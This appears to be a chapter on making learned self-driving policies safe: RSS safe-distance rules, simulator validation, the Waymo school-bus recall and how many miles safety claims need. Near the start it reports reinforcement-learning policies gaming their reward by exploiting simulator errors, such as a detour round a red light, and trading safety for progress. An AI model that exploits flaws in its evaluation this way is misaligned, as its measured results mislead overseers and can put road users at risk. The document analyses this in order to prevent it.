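When the overall score was its reward, the model made more progress but became less safe, the trade-off that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned about. The layered reward gives every unsafe plan between 0 and 1 point and every safe plan between 2 and 2.75. It counts progress only for safe plans and grades unsafe ones by how narrow the margin was and how late the violation occurred. This reward prevented the loss of safety without giving up progress or using an enormous penalty. But the collision score was no better than before reinforcement learning began.

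Even when a reward ranks all safe plans above all unsafe ones, a policy can gain by accepting more risk for more progress if outcomes are uncertain. Full progress earns 0.25 points. If an unsafe outcome subtracts 2 points, going from no progress to full progress raises the expected reward as long as it adds less than 12.5 percentage points to the risk of failure.

DriveSafer still scores zero on 340 of its four-second plans, or 2.8%. Experiments with failures at that rate can show which training methods work better, but they can't test an argument about accidents that happen once in a billion episodes.

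### A simulator validated for one policy

If designers can generate billions of episodes filled with hazards, the outcome depends on the simulator's accuracy. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that nobody can establish this accuracy once and for all. Suppose engineers have compared a simulator with real traffic for one policy, and the two accident probabilities agree to within 10⁻⁹. They then change the policy. With probability 10⁻⁸, the new policy does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident. The old policy never did this, so the engineers had no reason to model the confusion. The simulator therefore misses an accident probability ten times the 10⁻⁹ error bound. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy itself.

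The example proves that a simulator that is accurate for one policy may be inaccurate for another, but not how often this happens. Reinforcement learning makes such failures more likely than ordinary software changes do, because each update produces a new policy and favours whatever earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that exploits its mistakes, such as the detour round the red light.

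The Tartu models' results also depended on the simulator. Sisask and colleagues had to vary the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training for the cars to make meaningful progress in CARLA. About 84% of the red-light violations they reviewed there probably came from a difference in rules. CARLA penalises a car that has passed the stop line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, while their own simulator does not.

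Errors in the simulator matter more as accidents become rarer. As Gigaflow's policy improved, extremely rare bugs caused most of the remaining collisions and road departures. Some of the departures happened at gaps in the road surface less than a millimetre wide, which came from rounding in the map files. The team found such bugs by watching videos of the incidents. This method can find bugs that cause false crashes, but not bugs that hide real ones, because those leave no incident to watch.

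The assumptions behind a planner with hard constraints are narrower and easier to keep valid. The car's braking force is the same under any policy, so engineers can measure it once and reuse the result after every software update. People's reactions do depend on the policy, but a constraint that allows for the car ahead braking as hard as possible requires only that car's maximum braking rate, while a simulator requires a model of when and why people brake.

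The variance argument holds for a learner that meets hazards at their natural rate and learns only from accidents. A simulator can remove both conditions for any hazard that its designers have included and modelled correctly. Other hazards cause no accidents in the simulator, so the policy gets no signal about them, however large the penalty. They can be discovered only in real traffic, where an accident with probability p per trip still takes about 1/p trips to appear.

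## Traffic rules and physics as constraints on a learned driver

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has other cars in front, behind and on both sides, so it has nowhere to go if one of them swerves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this example in their 2017 paper to show that absolute safety, a guarantee that no accident can follow an action, is impossible in such traffic. Forbidding the situation would amount to keeping the car parked, because it arises on every motorway with more than two lanes.

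A safe set that allowed for anything other drivers might do would therefore contain almost no states in which a car is moving in traffic. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rules Mobileye published in that paper, gives the weaker guarantee that the car will never cause a crash, though it may still be in one.

Proving such a promise requires a definition of "cause". RSS starts from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It turns one interpretation of this principle into formulas that define when a situation is dangerous and what each driver must then do, called the proper response. A driver who fails to make the proper response before a crash is responsible for it.

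A car can follow RSS and still crash often, because RSS lets it brake at up to an agreed maximum at any time, even for no reason. If a driver following too closely then hits it, that driver is responsible under RSS. Other cars would keep running into a car that braked this way ten times a day, even though it would cause no accidents as RSS defines them.

### The distance to the car ahead

Suppose a front car at speed v_f suddenly brakes at b_f, the hardest braking the rules allow. The rear car, at speed v_r, takes ρ seconds to respond. In the worst case, it accelerates at rate a during that time, then brakes at b_r or harder.

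- During the response time, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ².
- It is then travelling at v_r + aρ and needs another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) to stop.
- The front car covers v_f²/(2b_f) before it stops.

The safe distance is what the rear car needs minus what the front car covers:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because RSS assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one. After their speeds match, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the start or at the end.

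Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 40 metres. The table shows how this distance changes with the assumptions, and how many cars an hour one lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly this distance.

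| Assumption | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 m | 1,590 |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m | 1,430 |
| The front car may stop instantly | 65 m | 1,020 |
| The rear car can also brake at 8 m/s² | 13 m | 4,040 |

The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than assumed. If the rear car follows 40 metres behind and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the rear car hits it at about 6 m/s. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would remove this risk, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because drivers would have to treat every car ahead as stationary.

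The rear car's braking makes the biggest difference in the table. Most cars can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, but not on a wet one.

### The proper response

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car may take any action during the response time except accelerating at more than a. It must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must not set off.

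The proof that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead is by induction, like the one for safe sets. When the situation becomes dangerous, the gap is still just large enough for the response to end without contact. The danger ends when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and the argument then repeats. The car never has to predict traffic beyond the end of one braking manoeuvre.

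RSS defines a safe sideways distance in a similar way, with a small margin because no car drives perfectly straight. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which of these distances became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so if one drifts towards the other, it must stop drifting, and neither has to brake. A car that catches up with another in the same lane is already too close sideways, so it must brake.

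Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues build the whole model from five rules of common sense:

1. Don't hit a car from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, do so.

The last rule covers other drivers' mistakes. If a neighbouring vehicle keeps drifting over when it should have stopped drifting, the car must brake or swerve, as long as this doesn't violate its proper response towards anyone else. It plans the manoeuvre assuming that the other vehicle will carry on as before. Such a manoeuvre may not exist, as the boxed-in car shows, so the rule reduces crashes but can't guarantee that the car will avoid them.

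Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that if every road user follows the rules, no collisions occur. On a road shared with human drivers, the proof rules out only the crashes for which the RSS car would be responsible.

### Knowledge that the rules supply

The 2017 paper treats driving as a reinforcement learning problem and applies RSS to the learned policy's commands. Ideally, those commands already satisfy the constraints. The constraints contain five kinds of knowledge that a policy would otherwise have to learn from experience, including from crashes that are too rare to provide enough examples.

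| Knowledge | What designers supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle dynamics | Response time and guaranteed braking | 0.5 s and 4 m/s² |
| Road layout | Positions measured along and across the lane | A car that follows a bend isn't moving sideways |
| Right of way | Which route has priority | The main road has priority over a side road with a stop sign |
| Occlusion | How fast hidden road users may be moving | Cross traffic behind a building keeps below a set speed |
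| Other people's behaviour | Limits on braking, acceleration and swerving | The car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² |

When a car approaches a main road from a side road, RSS counts the situation as safe as long as that car can still stop before the junction. Under a rule based on geometry alone, every driver on the main road would have to slow down, because from their point of view the car is moving sideways at high speed. A green light gives priority in the same way, but a driver who has room to brake must still do so for a car that is stuck in the junction.

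Hidden road users are harder to handle. If a car assumed that someone might come out from behind every obstacle at any speed, it could never pass a building or a parked van. RSS therefore lets the car rule out "unreasonable" situations, such as a hidden pedestrian suddenly running into the road.

In January 2026, a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time, according to NHTSA (2026), the US vehicle safety regulator. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) when it braked.

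With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², a car needs 7.4 metres to stop from that speed. To stop for a child who appears 3 metres ahead, it could drive no faster than 14 km/h. That would be unreasonably slow on most streets, but perhaps not outside a school in the morning. RSS allows the assumptions about hidden road users to vary by location, so whoever sets them also decides whether such a crash counts as the car's fault.

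Sometimes a hidden hazard leads to a crash with no clear culprit. Suppose a car follows another at a proper distance, and the one in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The following car may be unable to stop or swerve. Under RSS, the following car isn't to blame, because it was entitled to assume that the driver ahead kept a safe distance from whatever was in front. The driver who swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the crash.

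### Merging and the choice of numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want their rules to permit assertive driving. They reject, for example, a rule that lets cars change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because a car following it would block traffic. An RSS car may make others slow down, but it must leave them enough room to do so.

Whether the car can merge in dense traffic depends on the speed and spacing of the traffic and on how hard cars are assumed to brake. If a motorway lane carries 1,800 cars an hour at 20 m/s, the cars are 40 metres apart from front to front, with gaps of about 35 metres. A merging car at the same speed needs a safe distance ahead of it and another behind it, plus its own 5 metres. With the original assumptions, that comes to 86 metres, more than twice the average gap, so the car may wait at the end of the slip road for a long time. If all cars can be relied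 on to brake at 8 m/s², it needs only 31 metres, which is less than the average gap. In slow traffic, at 5 m/s, even the original assumptions require only 16 metres.

Human drivers often merge into gaps shorter than Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) allows, trusting the driver behind to slow down. A learned policy could pick up the same habit, but a strict RSS filter would block the merge until the other driver had made room.

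Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what every driver may expect of others. They also suggest different values for human and robot drivers and for wet or icy roads. An industry standard from 2022, IEEE 2846, lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model should make about other road users but does not set their values. A company that picks its own values has an incentive to choose lenient ones, because its cars can then drive more assertively and fewer of the resulting crashes count as their fault.

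### Rules that conflict

RSS avoids contradictions by treating each neighbour separately. The proper response to each one sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest limit. If one neighbour requires braking at 4 m/s² and another permits accelerating at 1 m/s², the car brakes at 4 m/s².

This works because no rule requires a car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider what would happen if drivers also had to accelerate when someone approached fast from behind. A car between a braking driver and a tailgater would then have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

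RSS leaves out many traffic laws because breaking them doesn't in itself create a risk of colliding with a particular road user. Some of these laws conflict. For example, if a delivery van blocks a lane next to a solid line, a driver can either wait behind it or cross the line.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposes ranking driving rules by importance. Each planned trajectory gets a score for how badly it breaks each rule. The planner prefers the trajectory that breaks the more important rule less, even if it breaks less important rules more. Designers may leave some pairs of rules unranked.

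A ranking makes priorities explicit, but someone still has to choose them. If staying on the correct side of the line ranks above making progress, the car waits behind a parked van until it moves. With the opposite order, the car crosses solid lines whenever that saves time. The sensible policy is to cross only if the lane is blocked and the other side is clear, which requires writing an exception into the rule.

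Strict ranking also works badly with small probabilities. If the top rule minimises the chance of hitting someone, a trajectory that lowers this chance by one in a billion beats every alternative, however slow or illegal it is. Designers therefore have to define a level of risk below which two trajectories count as equal. A rulebook also does not guarantee safety on its own, because it only selects the best available trajectory, and even that one may be unsafe.

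### Checking trajectories while driving

Online verification gives a guarantee like RSS's but computes it afresh for each traffic situation. In *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger and colleagues predict every position that other road users could reach in the next few seconds without breaking traffic rules. For instance, a car at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s² will be between 24 and 44 metres further along the road after two seconds. The autonomous car's planned trajectory must avoid all these positions, and the car keeps a fallback manoeuvre ready, as with any predictive filter.

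Because the predictions assume that others obey the law, the method has the same limits as RSS, and someone who drives illegally can still cause a crash. The two differ mainly in computation. RSS needs only a short formula for each neighbour, but it requires separate definitions for lanes, junctions and car parks. A reachability check handles any road shape in the same way but needs more computing during the drive.

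Both methods also have to allow for the delay between an event and the car's reaction. RSS does so with the response time. Cano Córdoba's thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), extends shields to work when observations arrive late and tests them in a driving simulator. It also applies probabilistic shields to self-parking cars.

### Learned drivers under safe-distance rules

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested safe-distance rules on a learned driver in the CARLA simulator. The car can speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lanes. At every step, a program checks the car's distance from the cars ahead and behind in its own lane and in the next one. A 16-row table lists which actions are allowed for each combination of results. If the main network picks a forbidden action, the choice passes to another network trained without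 that action, and so on until a network picks an allowed one.

The table compares this design with a deep Q-network that learns only from rewards, a Lagrangian method, and an earlier safe-distance check that picks a single network's highest-ranked allowed action. The last column is for traffic in which cars in the next lane sometimes cut in when the learner came close.

| Method | No collision, two lanes | No collision, exit | Took the exit | No collision, forced cut-ins |
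|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 8.6% | 62.1% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Lagrangian | 96.9% | 40.0% | 0% | 37.9% |
| Earlier check | 100% | 99.7% | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| Yan and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 80.2% | 92.9% |

In ordinary traffic, both checks worked as intended. The car also had no collisions during training in the two-lane task, while the learner without constraints crashed in every training episode. Much still depends on learning, however. In the exit task, the earlier check kept the car safe, but the car missed its exit more than half the time.

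When merging from a slip road, Yan and colleagues' car never collided and completed 89.8% of its merges. The unconstrained learner completed only 59.3%, even though it collided in just 2.7% of runs. In this test, then, the constraints didn't make the car merge less often. However, the other cars started at only 5 to 6 m/s and the learner was limited to 10 m/s, so the safe distances were far shorter than on a real motorway.

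The guarantee failed when forced cut-ins broke an assumption about other drivers. On a road with several lanes, the collision rate rose from 0 to 13.4%, while the average speed fell only from 7.3 to 6.7 m/s. Much of the remaining protection on two lanes came from extra rules that adapt the check to different situations. One of these rules treats a car near the lane line as being in both lanes. Without the extra rules, the share of collision-free runs dropped from 92.9% to 37.7%.

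The table of allowed actions also contains the contradiction that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned about. It forbids slowing down when the car behind is too close, so if the car ahead is also too close and the next lane isn't free, the only allowed action is to hold the current speed. Under RSS, the car would have to brake, and the car behind would be responsible for keeping its distance. A cut-in in heavy traffic can easily create this situation, so the table may have contributed to the collisions.

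Yan and colleagues gave the car the exact positions and speeds of the vehicles around it. Each run lasted at most 40 seconds, so 100 runs without a collision amount to little more than an hour of driving.

### The case against fixed rules

Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, argue that constraints of this kind are too rigid. In their example, a neighbouring car is in the same position in two scenes, but in one it will drive straight on and in the other it is about to turn across the learner's path. A cost based only on distance and speed is the same in both scenes. The boundary used to project unsafe actions is often fixed too, because designers estimate it once from recorded driving. The learner therefore behaves the same way in both scenes, although it needs to be cautious only when the car is about to turn.

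Their alternative predicts how the scene will develop and turns the predicted danger into a "fear" signal. When the signal is low, the car follows a policy that weighs reward against expected future danger. When it is high, the car switches to a policy that projects the action into a safe set. The boundary of this set depends on how hard the car must brake to avoid its most dangerous neighbours.

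Rong and colleagues tested the system at simulated intersections without traffic lights. It avoided collisions in 97.6% of episodes in one scene and 97.1% in a more complex one, and it finished faster than all 13 or so rival methods. Its safety lead was tiny. Each figure comes from three rounds of 150 episodes, so 97.6% means about 11 collisions, compared with about 12 for the best rival.

The car also drove closer to other vehicles. Its median time to collision (how long it would take to hit a neighbour if neither changed course) was 1.0 second in the first scene, compared with 1.7 seconds for a rival that avoided collisions in 97.1% of episodes. It also stayed within the speed limit less consistently than several rivals.

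The criticism applies to crude cost functions more than to RSS. If a neighbouring car could go straight on or turn, RSS requires the proper response for every route it might take, so the car using RSS doesn't need to predict its neighbour's intentions. This can make the car overcautious when the neighbour goes straight on. A system that relies on a learned prediction avoids that delay but gives up the safety proof, because the prediction can be wrong. Roughly one collision in 40 crossings is a high rate to accept in exchange for flexibility, though the rival methods did no better.

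### Separate checks in cars on the road

Hu and colleagues write in their review of motion planning that developers often restrict learned planners to higher-level choices, such as whether to change lanes. Conventional software then plans the exact path and acts as a safeguard. Mobileye's researchers proposed this division of labour in 2016, and the company builds RSS into the driving policy of its products.

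Other companies have described separate checks in less detail. NVIDIA's January 2026 announcement of its driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA describes a learned system that drives while a conventional safety system runs in parallel as a guardrail. A human driver supervises both. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), the company describes a model that produces trajectories along with signals for validating them.

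These documents show that companies which rely on learned planners also want a separate check on the plan. They don't establish which rules the checks enforce, how often the checks overrule the planner, or whether anyone has proved the checks correct. A check can enforce only the rules that someone has put into it.

### The school-bus recall

All 50 states require drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on a two-lane road without a median, though the rules for wider roads vary (Education Week, 2026). Waymo's fleet has few serious crashes but has repeatedly broken this simple rule.

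NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo updated its software on November 17. A week later, NHTSA emailed Waymo about 19 violations documented by the school district in Austin, Texas (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district wanted Waymo to stop driving at the times when children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined, saying the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

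Waymo's formal recall followed in December and covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo describes the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus would set off again before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm.

The report also mentions features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles. If these features made the cars set off early, one rule about giving way overrode another, the kind of conflict a rulebook should settle in advance.

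The violations continued after the update. On December 19, a Waymo car in Austin drove through the opposing lane past a bus with its stop arm out while a child was getting ready to cross, according to Education Week. Koopman, a researcher who specialises in self-driving car safety, concluded in the commentary *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

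An incident on January 12, 2026 had a different cause. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the car was unsure about the bus and asked a remote human assistant, who wrongly answered "No". Six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash. A perfect rule checker would have made the same mistake if it had relied on that answer. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another violation in Austin on March 25.

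Passing a stopped bus is dangerous because a child may step out from in front of it, but usually no child does, so this kind of failure rarely appears in crash statistics. A policy trained only on collisions would therefore get almost no signal that passing the bus is wrong. RSS wouldn't forbid it either if the car may assume that nobody hidden behind the bus will run into the road. The law is based on the opposite assumption, so a designer has to add the ban on passing as a separate rule.

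Education Week cites a survey-based estimate that human drivers in the United States break the rule against passing stopped school buses 42 million times a year. Austin's schools reported thousands of violations in one school year, and School Bus Fleet writes that officials attribute the vast majority to human drivers. These totals can't confirm Waymo's claim to be better than humans, because there are far more human drivers than Waymo vehicles. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group encountered.

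In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later violations, and has not yet reached a finding. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers about three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, and that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March.

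## How much evidence a claim of safe driving needs

Waymo has reported months without a school-bus citation. Whether that shows the fault is gone depends on how often the fault would have appeared if it were still there. The same is true of any safety claim based on miles driven, and the rarest failures appear so seldom that even many miles without one are weak evidence that they have been eliminated.

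### The 3/p rule

Suppose a car fails with probability p on each trip, independently of its other trips. The chance that it completes n trips without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A car that fails on a fraction p of its trips has a probability of about e^(−pn) of completing n trips without a failure. A test at 95% confidence must keep this probability at or below 5%, so n must be at least ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. To show that a car crashes on fewer than 1 in 10,000 trips, testers need about 30,000 trips without a crash.

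The test can continue after a crash, but each crash raises the number of trips required, to 4.7/p after one, 6.3/p after two and 7.8/p after three.

The rule also assumes that later trips resemble the ones in the test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a company can easily collect miles on empty roads, where other road users rarely challenge the car. Those miles are weak evidence of how it would drive in a busy city.

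### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. It started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred test cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to 435 million miles, and after three deaths to 711 million.

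Showing that a car is safer than human drivers can take far more driving. If its true death rate is 20% lower, a test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate is only 5% lower, the test needs 215 billion. Estimating a death rate close to that of human drivers to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles and would involve about 96 deaths, an unacceptable number for a test. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot establish safety by test-driving before they release their cars.

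Their hundred cars were more than any company was known to operate at the time, but fleets are now much larger. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo now adds about 50 million miles a quarter. The table shows how long a fleet driving at that pace would need to support different claims if the failure in question never happened.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free miles | Time at 50 million miles a quarter |
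|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million | 3 days |
| Fewer than 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million | 1 week |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million | 16 months |
| Less than one death per 30 billion miles | 90 billion | 450 years |

The first three rows use human rates for 2013. The last row is the target Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set in 2017, one death per billion hours. They start from a human rate of one death per million hours and assume society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. They also base the target partly on aviation, where one in a billion per hour is the probability that a wing comes off in mid-air. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles.

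Their starting estimate of one death per million hours is about three times too high. At 30 mph, it equals 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with the official rate of 1.09 for 2013. NHTSA's rates for later years, up to 2024, range from about 1.1 to 1.4. Their estimate would match the 2013 rate only if Americans drove at an average of 92 mph. The mistake makes their target easier, because a thousandfold improvement on the official rate would be one death in 92 billion miles, not 30 billion.

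The 30 billion miles they ask for are also too few. That distance corresponds to 1/p trials, where p is the probability of failure in each trial. They prove that a system has at least a 13.5% chance of getting through 1/p trials without a failure. The actual chance is close to e^(−1), or 37%, so 30 billion death-free miles would give only 63% confidence. Reaching 95% takes about 3/p trials, or 90 billion miles. Both corrections strengthen their conclusion that nobody can test a car to this standard by driving it.

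The choice of target matters much more than either correction. A company that only has to show that its cars match human drivers needs 275 million miles of driving. A large fleet can cover that distance, but only after the cars are on the road, so the first passengers and pedestrians have to rely on other evidence.

### Confidence from before the test

The 3/p rule assumes no prior knowledge of the car. Engineers who have analysed the car, tested its parts and run it in simulation already have some. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher who has studied this question describes an alternative, which is to ask how much the driving adds to the claims that the developers could already make. The researcher adds that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

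How safe a car appears after a test depends heavily on how likely engineers thought a flaw was beforehand. Suppose a car either causes deaths at a tenth of the human rate or, because of a hidden flaw, at three times that rate. It then drives 100 million miles without a death. A car without the flaw would do this 90% of the time, and a flawed one 3.8% of the time. If the engineers initially put the chance of a flaw at 10%, they should now put it at about 0.5%. If they started at 50%, they should now put it at about 4%.

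By the 3/p rule, those miles alone would only rule out rates above 3 deaths per 100 million miles. The engineering evidence can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed, but only if the initial estimate is well founded, because a company that starts with an unjustified 99% confidence can reach almost any conclusion it wants.

### What a software change does to old miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that testing has to start again if a single line of the planning software changes, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure. This is correct if the engineers know nothing about the change, but if they can limit its effects, some of the old evidence still applies.

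Suppose engineers replay recorded drives through the new software and find that it acts differently once in 10,000 miles. They want the change to add no more than 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about half the human rate. Those miles would include 10,000 changed actions, so at most one in 20,000 can lead to a death. By the 3/p rule, they need 60,000 changed actions without a death to show this.

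Those 60,000 actions would take 600 million miles to appear on the road, so the comparison doesn't reduce the driving needed. But it identifies which situations to test, and engineers can recreate 60,000 of them in a simulator or on a track, provided the tests are realistic. Recorded drives can't show how other drivers would react to the new action, and the same problem prevents anyone from validating a simulator once and for all.

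The effects of such changes are harder to contain in a learned system. An engineer who edits a rule for roundabouts can often show that the edit has no effect on motorways. Retraining a network changes weights that it uses in every situation, and research on intrinsic fear found that a network can forget how to avoid a danger it no longer encounters.

Crash statistics usually combine many versions of the software. Waymo says it pools all its driverless miles because smaller groups would give less statistical power, and that recent miles dominate the total as the fleet grows. It assesses each new release separately before deployment. If Waymo released a new version every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Even if no one died, those miles could only rule out rates above 18 deaths per 100 million miles, about 16 times the human figure. The pooled miles show how safe these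 versions have been on average, but applying that average to the newest version requires confidence in the process that approved it.

### Testing two sensor systems separately

Redundancy can greatly reduce the testing needed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing systems, using different kinds of sensors, should be able to detect any object. They say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving is then enough to support a claim of one death per billion hours.

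If the two systems' errors are independent and each system misses something critical in one hour out of 32,000, the chance that both do so in the same hour is 1/32,000 × 1/32,000, or about one in a billion. Testing each system to the one-in-32,000 level takes 3 × 32,000 hours, or roughly 95,000. At 30 mph, this is less than 3 million miles, instead of 90 billion.

Engineers can also do this testing on recordings, because the driving policy affects what a camera records much less than it affects how other drivers react. They can run a new version of the detection software on the same recordings the next day.

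If the errors coincide, most of the benefit disappears. A low sun can blind a camera while radar still works, but heavy rain can weaken both. The two systems may also share a power supply, a map or a gap in their training data. The chance that both miss is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

Suppose B misses 1% of the objects that A misses. The two then fail together in about one hour out of 3 million, which is more than 300 times the target rate. Human drivers cause a death about that often, assuming an average of 30 mph, although not every missed object leads to a death.

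To confirm that the errors are independent enough, testers would have to show that B misses at most 1 in 32,000 of the objects that A misses. By the 3/p rule, they need about 95,000 cases in which A missed something and B did not. A misses something only once in 32,000 hours, so collecting those cases takes about 3 billion hours. The whole saving therefore depends on the assumption of independence, which normal driving can't verify any faster than the original target. Engineers have to support it with other evidence, such as the different physics of cameras and radar and deliberate tests in rain, fog and glare.

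Redundant sensors also don't correct a bad decision based on correct information. Mobileye relies on RSS to prevent such decisions, so its claim covers only crashes that the car causes.

### Searching for likely failures

A simulator lets testers choose the situations a car faces. Many developers build a catalogue of scenarios and check that the car handles each one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that developers may tune a car to pass these scenarios, and that passing them is weak evidence that the car will handle similar ones outside the catalogue.

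Some test scenarios come from real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This tests the software on situations in which humans crashed, but not on those that humans handle easily and a machine might not.

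Adaptive stress testing looks for the machine's own weaknesses. Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and Koren and colleagues applied it in 2018 to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. A second program controls everything uncertain in the simulation, such as the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. It searches for the most probable sequence of these disturbances x₁, x₂, … that ends in a collision:

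maximise Σ log P(x_t), provided that a collision occurs

The search can itself use reinforcement learning. At each step the program receives log P(x_t), which is a small penalty for a likely disturbance and a large one for an unlikely one. If the simulation ends without a collision, the program receives a further penalty that grows with the distance by which the car missed the pedestrian. The program can use this penalty to learn whether it is getting closer to a crash before it has found one.

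Suppose there are two ways to make the car hit the pedestrian. In the first, the pedestrian steps out without looking (probability 0.01) and the sensors lose track for two successive frames (0.01 each), so the combined probability is one in a million. In the second, the pedestrian sprints into the road and then turns back, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the combined probability is one in 100 million. The search should report the first, which is more likely and therefore more urgent to fix.

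Stress testing is good at finding faults but poor at showing that none are left. The search returns one likely failure and doesn't estimate the overall failure rate. For example, ten thousand different failure sequences, each with a probability of one in a billion, would together be ten times as likely as a single one-in-a-million sequence, but the search would rank each of them far below it. Estimating the total probability requires a method such as importance sampling. The search can also miss failures, and all its probabilities come from the designers' model of pedestrians and sensors.

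### Wayve's case for learned drivers

Wayve, a London company, builds driving systems in which one neural network does most of the processing that turns sensor data into planned motion. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E et al., 2021) argues that safety requirements don't rule out such a design.

They first argue that the network is only one part of the car, while the safety case covers the whole system, including the engineering work to verify it. Developers can surround the network with simpler, interpretable components that can't drive well in general but can prevent specific kinds of harm. For example, if the network is uncertain what to do, a simpler system can take over and stop the car.

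For everything else, Hawke and colleagues rely on a large and growing body of evidence from driving. They compare this with medicine and expect similar methods to make it possible to revalidate a learned driver quickly after each change, though they call this an open question.

They also criticise the alternative, a conventional system that first reduces the sensor data to a list of objects chosen by its designers. Such a system may misinterpret a person pushing a bicycle because no category fits. This is also a serious problem for RSS, because its proofs apply only to the objects on the list. If the list is wrong, even a perfect rule can lead to a crash.

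Four years earlier, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye had called the reliance on accumulated evidence naive, because it requires so many miles and has to start again after every change. They also object that a system developed through data is hard to explain, and that people will need to know the reason if a car kills someone. Hawke and colleagues don't dispute this need. They list interpreting failures among the unsolved problems in learned driving, such as finding out whether a car ran a red light because it didn't detect the light or because it matched the light to another lane.

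Mobileye and Wayve both want a component outside the network that can overrule it, but they disagree about how much it has to cover. In Mobileye's design, the rules apply to every decision and prevent a whole class of crashes. Wayve's components each address a particular known failure, and the company has to measure the remaining risk on the road.

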